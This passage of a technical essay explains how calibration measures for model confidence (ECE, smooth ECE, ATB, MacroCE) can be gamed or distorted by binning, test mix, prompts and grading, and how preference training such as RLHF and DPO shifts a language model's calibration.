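A has only tied with B so far, but on a real test A's ECE can be lower than B's and never higher. Suppose 90% and 50% are the true rates and chance decides which answers are right. The observed accuracies will then differ a little from the true rates, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. Over many tests, A's ECE would average about 0.010 and B's about 0.014. The two systems tie when accuracy on both subjects deviates in the same direction. When the deviations go in opposite directions, they partly cancel in A's single bin,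 but their sizes are added together in B's score.

A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value on a sample is lowest when the system reports the true probabilities. ECE is therefore not truthful, and the difference can be much larger than it is for A and B. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event's true probability is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3. The example uses ECE without bins, so only forecasts with exactly the same value form a group.

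An honest forecaster reports the true probabilities, which all lie between 1/3 and 2/3. These are almost certainly all different, so grouping events by stated probability puts each event in its own group. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, at least 1/3 away from the stated probability, so the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3 however many events there are. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a single group, whose observed frequency approaches 0.5 as the sample grows, so their ECE approaches 0. A forecaster who always says 0.55 is miscalibrated, but their ECE approaches 0.05, which is still lower than the honest forecaster's.

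Evaluators of language models use bins, which greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 events and ten equal bins, the honest forecaster in this example would have an average ECE of about 0.025, while the one who always says 0.5 would have an average of about 0.013.

Hartline and colleagues also prove, more generally, that replacing every confidence with the average of them all never raises the ECE, whatever the confidences and outcomes. With a constant confidence, the ECE is the absolute difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which equals the absolute value of the average gap across the original groups. The original ECE is the average of the groups' absolute gaps, which can't be smaller. The 100 answers with confidences of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, had an ECE of 0.08. If the system had said 0.78 every time, its ECE would have been 0.04.

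The same holds for ECE with squared gaps, with or without bins, and for two newer measures meant to improve on ECE. One is the smooth calibration error, which replaces the bins with weights that vary gradually with confidence. The other is the distance to calibration, how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated. Replacing every confidence in a set with the set's average never worsens the score on either measure.

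However, a system that is overconfident throughout can't lower its ECE by always stating its average confidence. C's average confidence is 0.77, so if it stated 0.77 every time, its ECE would still be 0.07. ECE still detects this overconfidence, but it doesn't reward a system for varying its confidence.

### Saying 50% when you know it will rain

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has more ways to improve the score. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, which we can describe as weather in blocks of three days. On the first day of each block, the chance of rain is 50%. The second day is always dry and the third is always wet, and the forecaster knows this.

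An honest forecaster announces 0%, 50% and 100%. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are always right, but each day with a 50% forecast is like a coin toss, so it rarely rains on exactly half of those days. Over 300 days, the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013.

A dishonest forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly 0. Like the honest forecaster, she announces 50% on the first day, and she knows that the second day will be dry and the third rainy. If it rains on the first day, she announces 50% on the second and 100% on the third. If the first day is dry, she announces 0% on the second and 50% on the third. Every block then contains two forecasts of 50%, one followed by rain and one by a dry day, so she is perfectly calibrated even though she withheld what she knew on one day in each block. Her Brier score is 0.167, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.083, because a proper scoring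 rule penalizes her for withholding that information.

This kind of gain doesn't require unusual weather patterns. Haghtalab and colleagues show that whenever the outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error over T days grows at least in proportion to √T. A strategic forecaster can keep it far smaller. The honest forecaster's disadvantage per day in smooth calibration error shrinks as the record gets longer, but for ECE there are cases where it doesn't.

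Their remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on about half the days, chosen at random, and average over all such selections. The forecaster no longer knows which earlier deviations will count, so they gain little by offsetting them. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor. But this measure places no limit on what people can lose by acting on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that in this day-by-day setting no measure can at once provide such a limit, give low error to correct forecasts of a fair coin, and be truthful. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, and they offer a measure for that case that comes close to having all three properties.

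### Calibration without any knowledge

The dishonest forecaster knew something about the weather, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated while knowing nothing. In their game, Nature chooses any sequence of wet and dry days, and the forecaster tries to make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can keep the forecasts from being calibrated. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes how the opponent can do this by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then followed by rain and every other forecast by a dry day, so each forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, and the opponent has to decide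 on the weather without seeing the random choice, the forecaster can achieve calibration whatever the opponent does.

A simple method is for the forecaster to use only multiples of 10% and keep a running balance for each. The balance for 50%, for example, is the number of wet days that followed a forecast of 50%, minus the number those forecasts implied. If some forecast has a balance of exactly zero, the forecaster can use that one. Otherwise, since the balance for 0% can never be negative and the balance for 100% can never be positive, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive balance and the higher has a negative one.

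Suppose these are 50%, with three wet days too many, and 60%, with three too few. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them:

| | Forecast is 50% | Forecast is 60% | Average change in the total imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | Imbalance grows by 0.5 | Imbalance shrinks by 0.4 | +0.05 |
| It stays dry | Imbalance shrinks by 0.5 | Imbalance grows by 0.6 | +0.05 |

The average change is the same whether or not it rains, so Nature can't increase it by choosing the outcome. The small increase of 0.05 comes from the distance between the two forecasts, and the forecaster can reduce it by using finer steps. When the two imbalances differ, the forecaster is more likely to choose the forecast with the smaller one.

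Foster and Vohra's procedure reduces error slowly. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, it guarantees that the total error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average error per day shrinks roughly like 1 over the cube root of T. Reducing that average by a factor of ten would take about a thousand times as many days. Later work has improved this rate slightly.

Foster and Hart conclude that calibration is the wrong test of expertise because anyone can make their calibration error arbitrarily small. They recommend using the Brier score instead. They also show that a forecaster's calibration can be improved day by day without losing the resolution that reflects real knowledge.

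A language model could not run Foster and Vohra's procedure during an ordinary test, because the procedure requires feedback on each forecast before the next, and a model answering a fixed list of questions gets none. On such a test, giving the base rate as the confidence for every answer is a simpler way to get the same result. A developer might do this deliberately, or a correction method might shift the confidences towards the base rate. Si and colleagues saw something close to this shift when they applied temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with one fitted parameter, to the collection where accuracy was 24.5%. The ECE fell from 0.444 to 0.137, but all the confidences ended up between 0.1 and 0.5.

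### A calibration measure that doesn't reward misreporting

Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement for ECE called the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. Choose a threshold q at random between 0 and 1, and divide the answers into those with confidence below q and those with confidence of at least q. In each group, add up confidence minus outcome over all the answers and square the sum. Add the two squares, divide by N², where N is the number of answers, and average over all possible thresholds:

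ATB = average over q of (1/N²) × [ (Σ_{cᵢ < q} (cᵢ − yᵢ))² + (Σ_{cᵢ ≥ q} (cᵢ − yᵢ))² ]

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

To see why this is truthful, let pᵢ be the true probability that answer i is correct. For any fixed group of answers, the expected squared sum has two parts:

E[(Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ))²] = (Σ(cᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is the variance of the number of correct answers, which is the sum of the variances of the individual outcomes because they are independent. The total of these variances across both groups is the same however the answers are divided, so a system can't reduce this part of the score by changing its confidence to move answers between groups. The other part is never negative and is 0 if every cᵢ equals pᵢ, so honest reporting always achieves the lowest expected score.

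Ordinary ECE with squared gaps lacks this property because it divides each group's squared sum by the size of the group. Every group then contributes about the same amount of noise regardless of its size, so a system can lower its expected error by putting all its answers into one group. Hartline and colleagues point out that using groups of equal size also solves the problem if ties are broken at random, which would be a smaller change to current practice.

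The proof requires the outcomes to be independent given the probabilities, but outcomes on test questions aren't always independent in this way. If ten questions depend on one passage that a model has misread, it may get all ten wrong, and the variances no longer simply add.

More importantly, ATB doesn't measure discrimination. The part of the score that depends on the confidences is 0 for both A and B, so both have an expected ATB of (500 × 0.09 + 500 × 0.25) / 1,000², or 0.00017. C's is 0.0041. A and B therefore tie on ATB and rank above C, as they do on ECE.

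If the questions are a random sample, so that the mix of history and dosages varies, only honest reporting achieves the lowest expected score. The expected ATB of a calibrated system is then its Brier score divided by N, which is 0.00021 for A and 0.00017 for B. This favours B, but the difference is much smaller than the chance variation in the score from one test to the next.

A better calibration formula couldn't fix this. Hartline and colleagues require the error of a calibrated system to approach 0 as the sample grows, since otherwise the measure would indicate miscalibration where there is none. Because A is calibrated, any measure that meets this requirement must eventually give it a score near 0. The Brier score is truthful and penalizes A, but it fails the requirement: a forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 however many tosses there are. Even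 a truthful calibration measure, which doesn't reward a system for hiding information, can therefore offer little reward for having it.

### A measure that rewards exaggeration

Si and colleagues take the opposite approach. They want a score that favours high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, and they propose the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE. It is the average of two numbers:

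MacroCE = ½ × [ average of (1 − confidence) over correct answers + average confidence over wrong answers ]

The score gives correct answers and wrong answers half the weight each, however many there are of each, so a very accurate system can't score well just by being confident about everything. Any constant confidence c gets ½ × [(1 − c) + c] = 0.5, so always stating the base rate no longer has an advantage over stating any other constant.

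For B, the average of 1 − confidence over correct answers is (450 × 0.1 + 250 × 0.5) / 700, or 0.243. The average confidence over wrong answers is (50 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5) / 300, or 0.567. B's MacroCE is therefore 0.405, better than A's 0.5. But now suppose a system D gives the same answers as B and says 1 where B says 0.9, and 0 where B says 0.5. The two averages become 250/700 and 50/300, and MacroCE improves to 0.262:

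| System | Confidence (history, dosages) | ECE | Expected ATB | MacroCE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.500 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.90, 0.50 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.405 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.97, 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0041 | 0.405 | 0.175 |
| D | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.0652 | 0.262 | 0.30 |

D states 100% confidence in its history answers, though one in ten is wrong, and 0% confidence in its dosage answers, though half are right. Its Brier score is worse than that of A, which states the same confidence for every answer, yet D ranks first by MacroCE.

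This happens for every system, because MacroCE depends only on the difference between average confidence on correct answers and average confidence on wrong ones. B and C tie because adding 0.07 to every confidence leaves that difference unchanged. Stretching the confidences apart increases the difference, which lowers MacroCE. The score is lowest when answers whose true chance of being correct is above the base rate get a confidence of 1 and those below it get 0. For a system that is right 35% of the time, minimizing MacroCE therefore means giving 100% confidence to an answer with a 40% chance of being correct. MacroCE is better understood as a measure of discrimination that also rewards extreme confidences than as a measure of calibration.

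Si and colleagues intended part of this. They chose absolute errors over squared ones because squared errors favour confidences in the middle of the range, which they consider less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They acknowledge that some applications need middling confidences to express real uncertainty, and that MacroCE encourages a system to give high or low ones instead.

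The paper's own method for assigning confidence, ConsCal, compares the final answer with the answers from five versions of the program saved during training. It outputs 1 if enough of them agree and 0 otherwise, never a value in between. On the first collection of questions, its MacroCE was lower than that of temperature scaling (0.317 against 0.425), but its ECE was higher (0.331 against 0.047).

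To find out which method people would find more useful, Si and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether each of 100 answers was correct. Each group of five saw a different kind of confidence, or none. The researchers scored the judgments with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that people accepted. F1 was 0.46 without any confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. MacroCE, unlike ECE, therefore predicted which method would help more.

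The study is small, and its task suits a method with only yes-or-no output, because people had to accept or reject each answer. ConsCal also uses information that temperature scaling lacks, which is whether the program changed its answer during training, so the result doesn't show that the extreme numbers themselves helped. Among the same 100 answers, only 53% of those to which ConsCal gave a confidence of 1 were correct. That may be good enough for sorting answers from a program that is right 35% of the time, but a user who took the number literally would be wrong about almost half of them.

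## How the test set, the bins and the prompt change the score

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0.10. If three quarters of the questions are easy, the same behavior gives an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% and an ECE of 0.

The model is underconfident by 10 points on easy questions and overconfident by 30 on hard ones, so if a share w of the questions is easy, the ECE is |0.3 − 0.4w|, which ranges from 0 to 0.30. A developer could deliberately choose a mix that lowers the ECE, but test sets also differ in difficulty for ordinary reasons.

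### Easy and hard question sets

Real models behave somewhat like this one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All 11 date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

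Averaging the figures for the 11 models gives the following, with the lowest accuracy first:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Rate a supplied answer, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Guess a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
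| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |

The models were overconfident on the four harder sets and underconfident on the two easy ones, SciQ and SAT-EN. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues report 9 points of overconfidence overall, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. (The table's averages, weighted by the number of questions, are 81% and 72%, the same gap.) But a study that used only the two easy sets would have found the same models underconfident.

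Claude Sonnet 3.7 comes close to the invented model. Its average confidence was 81% on the logic puzzles, where it was right 42% of the time, and 84% on reading comprehension, where it was right 98% of the time. Its ECE was 0.39 on the puzzles and 0.14 on the reading questions. On a test of about three quarters reading questions and one quarter puzzles, its average confidence would equal its accuracy.

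The choice of questions also changes which model looks best. GPT-o3 had the lowest ECE of all 11 models on BoolQ (0.04) and HaluEval (0.02), but the highest on SciQ (0.15). Its average confidence was 83% on both BoolQ and SciQ, but its accuracy was 86% on BoolQ and 98% on SciQ.

These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

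Their explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. If accuracy falls by 80 points and confidence by only 45, a model that was underconfident on the easy questions will be overconfident on the hard ones. They measured how strongly overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy and 1 means roughly that it doesn't change. Chat models averaged 0.73 and reasoning models 0.17. The reasoning models' lower average may come partly from memory, because GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often quoted specific values from the life tables. The two Claude Sonnet models almost never did, but they still scored 0.18 and 0.33.

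### Bins and chance

The ECE of a fixed set of answers depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose a system gives 500 answers at confidence 0.80, of which 90% are correct, and 500 at 0.85, of which 75% are correct. A bin that runs from 0.8 up to but not including 0.9 contains all the answers. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.825, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10. The ECE is also 0.10 if the bins keep their original width but include their upper edge instead of their lower one, because the answers at 0.80 then fall into the bin below.

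Bins usually have equal width. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most answers land in the top one or two bins and the rest are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. Nixon and colleagues ranked methods for correcting an image classifier's confidence with different numbers of bins, from 10 to 50, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Equal-mass bins are better, but the ranking still depends a good deal on how many bins are used.

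Wide bins can make the score too low. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, a binned score never exceeds the true calibration error, because averaging within a bin can cancel opposite errors but can't create new ones. For an image classifier on ImageNet photographs, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and concluded from finer bins that the real error was at least twice that. This conclusion needs some caution because finer bins can also raise the score by chance.

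Suppose a bin holds 20 answers at confidence 0.7, and each has a 0.7 chance of being correct, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. The expected number of correct answers is 14, but exactly 14 will be correct only about 19% of the time. With 13 or 15 correct, accuracy differs from confidence by 0.05. With 12 or 16, it differs by 0.10. The average gap over all possible results is about 0.08. These gaps don't cancel across bins because ECE takes their absolute values.

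For a bin of n answers with true accuracy a, the expected gap from chance is roughly

0.8 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

For 200 calibrated answers with confidences all very close to 0.7, the expected ECE is 0.026 with one bin and 0.08 with ten bins of 20 answers each. For 2,000 such answers in one bin, it is 0.008.

The formula also implies that chance affects some models more than others, since a(1 − a) is largest when accuracy is 50%. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared image classifiers from one family on about 40,000 images. The number of bins determined whether the more accurate classifiers appeared better or worse calibrated. Chance added little to the ECE with 15 bins of 2,667 images each, but with 5,000 bins of 8 images each, it raised the ECE of the less accurate classifiers most.

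Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these errors by simulating confidences and outcomes from a known calibration curve, so they could compare the measured score with the true one. Their experiments use squared gaps. With the standard equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 examples consistently appeared to have a large calibration error. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. These thresholds come from confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and would be somewhat different for a model that is nearly always confident. Still, Michael and colleagues' study has only 86 logic puzzles after exclusions, which is enough to establish an error of 0.39 but not to rank models whose errors differ by a few points.

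LifeEval largely avoids this problem because it compares each stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single outcome. For ordinary tests, Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins with one of two corrections. An older method, which works best for models that are already well calibrated, estimates how much chance adds to each bin and subtracts it. Their own method, which works best for miscalibrated models, increases the number of bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. They argue for this assumption in the case of models trained to maximize likelihood, but their argument doesn't extend to a number that a language model writes in its answer.

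### Smoothing instead of binning

Bins can also make the ECE jump when stated confidence changes too little for a user to notice. System A in the previous section stated 0.70 for all its history and dosage answers and had an ECE of 0. Suppose it had stated 0.699 for history and 0.701 for dosages. With ten bins and a boundary at 0.7, the history answers (90% accurate) and the dosage answers (50% accurate) would fall into different bins, and the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.20.

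Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average that changes gradually. For each answer, take the outcome minus the confidence. At every point t on the confidence scale, add up these differences, giving each a weight that falls off along a bell curve as the answer's confidence gets further from t. Then take the absolute value and add up over the whole scale:

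smooth ECE = ∫ | (1/N) Σᵢ K(t, cᵢ) × (yᵢ − cᵢ) | dt

As before, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is its outcome. K is the bell curve, adjusted so that no weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1. This measure differs from the similarly named smooth calibration error.

The width of the bell curve, σ, works much like the width of a bin. A wider curve lets more errors cancel and can only lower the score. Błasiok and Nakkiran's procedure automatically sets σ to the value at which it equals the score. They prove that the confidences could then be made perfectly calibrated by moving them by an average of at most the score plus σ.

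For the version of System A that states 0.699 and 0.701, smooth ECE is about 0.013, ignoring random variation, because the two sets of errors have nearly the same weights everywhere and almost cancel. System A itself still scores 0, so smoothing removes the jump but not the cancellation between subjects.

Some researchers choose σ themselves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with binned ones. In the System A example, this would give a smooth ECE of about 0.003 instead of 0.013, so researchers also need to report the settings they use for a smooth ECE.

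It is less clear how much the choice between bins and smoothing matters in practice. Błasiok and Nakkiran show one dataset that scores 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with their method. In experiments they call initial, Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, found that binned ECE and another smoothed version followed each other closely on pretrained image classifiers. Binning is more difficult with stated confidences that cluster on a few round numbers than with an image classifier's finely graded probabilities.

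### How the evaluator obtains the confidence

A language model's calibration score also depends on how the evaluator gets a confidence number from it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods. Ten use token probabilities, four use the model's assessment of itself, and 13 measure consistency by repeating the same question and checking how much the answers agree.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports ECE for the same models under four methods, on three collections of factual claims. These are the results for GPT-4o:

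| Method | SciFact | FeLMWk | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.371 | 0.196 | 0.400 |
| Token probability | 0.368 | 0.220 | 0.407 |
| Consistency | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.273 |
| Token probability and consistency combined | 0.335 | 0.173 | 0.304 |

On HoVER, the ECE ranges from 0.273 to 0.407 depending on the method. Verbalized and token confidence have similar ECEs on all three collections, and consistency accounts for most of the spread. The choice of collection changes the ECE even more. For verbalized confidence, it is 0.196 on FeLMWk and 0.400 on HoVER. The paper concludes that its combined method has the lowest ECE nearly everywhere, but for GPT-4o, plain consistency has a lower ECE on two of the three collections.

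Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probability for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE, but they warn against giving this difference much weight because the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, so its probability mostly reflects the preceding sentence. If the same model were asked for the letter without written reasoning, it would give a different token probability and perhaps a different answer.

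A fair comparison of methods has to keep the answer and the prompt the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) checks whether published comparisons do this. It notes that in one case the prompt already asks for confidence, so even the token-based score comes from a model that has been told to assess itself.

"Verbalized confidence" also refers to several procedures. Michael and colleagues ask for the answer and the confidence together and, on multiple-choice questions, rescale the numbers for all the options to add up to 1. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its full response and then asks for a number from 0 to 100. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) averages ten such ratings. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) collects several answers, each with a stated confidence, and gives more weight to those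 that agree with the majority.

The wording of the prompt may also affect the score. For HaluEval, Michael and colleagues told each model that it had written the supplied answer. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 96% and an ECE of 0.45, compared with 60% and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. They didn't try another wording, so we can't tell how much of Claude Sonnet 4's confidence came from its judgment of the answers and how much came from being told that it had written them.

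Models also round their stated confidences. On LifeEval, 91% of those from chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points, but it puts many answers exactly on the edge of a bin. Michael and colleagues' formula for ECE groups 0.80 with 0.75, while their calibration plots group it with 0.85. In the example with 500 answers at 0.80 and 500 at 0.85, that difference alone changed the ECE from 0 to 0.10.

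### Who decides what is correct

The accuracy in each bin depends on the grader, which may be an answer key, a person or another model. Suppose a system states 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time. A strict grader that rejects 5% of the correct answers, perhaps for unusual phrasing, will record 76% accuracy. A lenient grader that accepts a fifth of the wrong answers will record 84%. The ECE is 0.04 in both cases, but the system looks overconfident under the strict grader and underconfident under the lenient one.

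Evaluators also have to decide how to handle answers that don't fit the format. Michael and colleagues dropped responses they couldn't parse, along with 54 in which the model hedged with words such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. Using the same questions for all models makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining questions may be easier than the original set, and dropping the hedged answers excludes cases where a model did express doubt.

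Excluding answers whose stated confidence can't be read can leave almost no data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the program could read a verbalized confidence in only three cases. A reader could learn almost nothing about the model from an ECE computed on those three.

### What a report has to state

For readers to compare two calibration scores, each report needs to give at least:

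- the test set, the number of answers, and the accuracy on them, with separate results for easier and harder parts if possible
- the number and type of bins, which edge each bin includes, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared (for smooth ECE, how σ was chosen)
- the full prompt, and the steps that turned the model's output into a confidence
- the grading method, and how many answers the evaluator excluded and why

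Accuracy belongs on the list because of the hard-easy effect. If one model has an ECE of 0.05 at 80% accuracy and another has 0.12 at 97%, the difference in ECE may come from the difficulty of the questions. Minderer and colleagues also recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together because changing the bins often changes how models rank by ECE, but rarely changes which models no other model beats on both accuracy and ECE.

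It would also help to report the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. An evaluator can estimate this by keeping the model's confidences, marking each answer correct at random with probability equal to its confidence, computing the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times. If the simulated scores average 0.025, a measured ECE of 0.03 is little evidence of miscalibration, and a score of 0.02 for another model is little evidence that it is better calibrated.

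## What preference training does to calibration

It is hard to tell why two models differ in calibration if they were tested with different questions, bins or prompts. Testing one model before and after a stage of training can keep all of these the same, so it gives better evidence of what that stage does.

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, and trains the model to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO)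 trains the language model on the choices directly, without a separate reward model.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) uses part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Confidence was the probability the model gave to an answer letter. OpenAI calls the pretrained version "highly calibrated" and reports that post-training hurt calibration significantly. RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs facts with appealing falsehoods. Post-training can therefore improve a model's answers on one test while making its confidence less accurate on another.

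OpenAI's reliability diagrams plot the probabilities of all four options, while ECE as defined earlier uses only the option the model chose, so the two can give very different errors. Suppose a model always gives 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of the others, and its choice is right 70% of the time. The gap is 0.27 for the chosen option and 0.09 for each of the others, which are correct 10% of the time on average. Averaged over all four options, the error is (0.27 + 3 × 0.09) / 4 = 0.135, half the error for the chosen options alone.

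OpenAI compared calibration only before and after post-training, so its result doesn't show which stage made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separates the stages by comparing the base model Mistral-7B with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It counts responses with the same meaning as one answer. The first two versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training was the cause, though only for one small model.

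### Why pretraining favours calibration

In pretraining, the model's loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Take a kind of exam question where only A and B are plausible, and B is the next token 70% of the time. If the model gives B a probability of p, its expected loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.95, so a model that overstates its confidence this much does worse than one that assigns a probability of 0.5. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

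Even so, image classifiers trained with this loss are often overconfident. A classifier may go through a small training set many times and assign probabilities near 1 to labels it has memorized. This is less of a problem in pretraining, where there is too much text for a language model to memorize most of it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes that a base model should be calibrated on a kind of question if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A researcher can test this by adding a small set of trainable parameters to the model and training it to output that distribution directly. This expectation of calibration applies to answers given without written reasoning, because before a long calculation, a model may have no easy way to predict which answer it will reach.

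Model size had little effect on calibration in these experiments. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, even though small models are usually less accurate.

The log loss also rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a popular mistake, the best prediction gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. On exam questions, predicting the text and predicting the truth are largely the same, because the letter that follows the question is usually the correct answer. They differ on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and there the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Good calibration on exams is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on popular misconceptions.

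### How a reward changes the probabilities

RLHF training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward. The model being trained gives y probability π(y), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y). The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers the model being trained produces, and β sets the size of the penalty.

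At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain from moving a little probability to answer y is r(x, y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. This quantity must therefore be equal for all answers, which means that

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When there are two answers, training multiplies the odds of the first by exp(lead / β), where the lead is its reward minus the reward of the second.

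Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.30, and the first has a reward lead of 1. With β = 0.5, the odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × e² = 17.2, so the probability of the first answer becomes 0.945. If such answers are still right 70% of the time, the model is now overconfident by almost 25 points. A smaller β makes the gap larger:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability after training | Gap if accuracy stays at 70% |
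|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 | 0.30 |

The formula gives the ideal result of training. In practice, training stops before reaching that optimum, and the model has to apply what it learned to questions it was never rewarded on.

The size of the gap also depends on accuracy staying the same. Suppose instead that the reward lead of 1 always goes to the correct answer, and that the model learns to predict this on new questions. With β = 0.5, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.945 on 70% of the questions, and from 0.30 to 0.76 on the rest. The model is then right every time with an average confidence of 0.89, so it is underconfident by 11 points. A calibrated model becomes overconfident on average only if training increases its confidence more than its accuracy.

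### From a majority to near certainty

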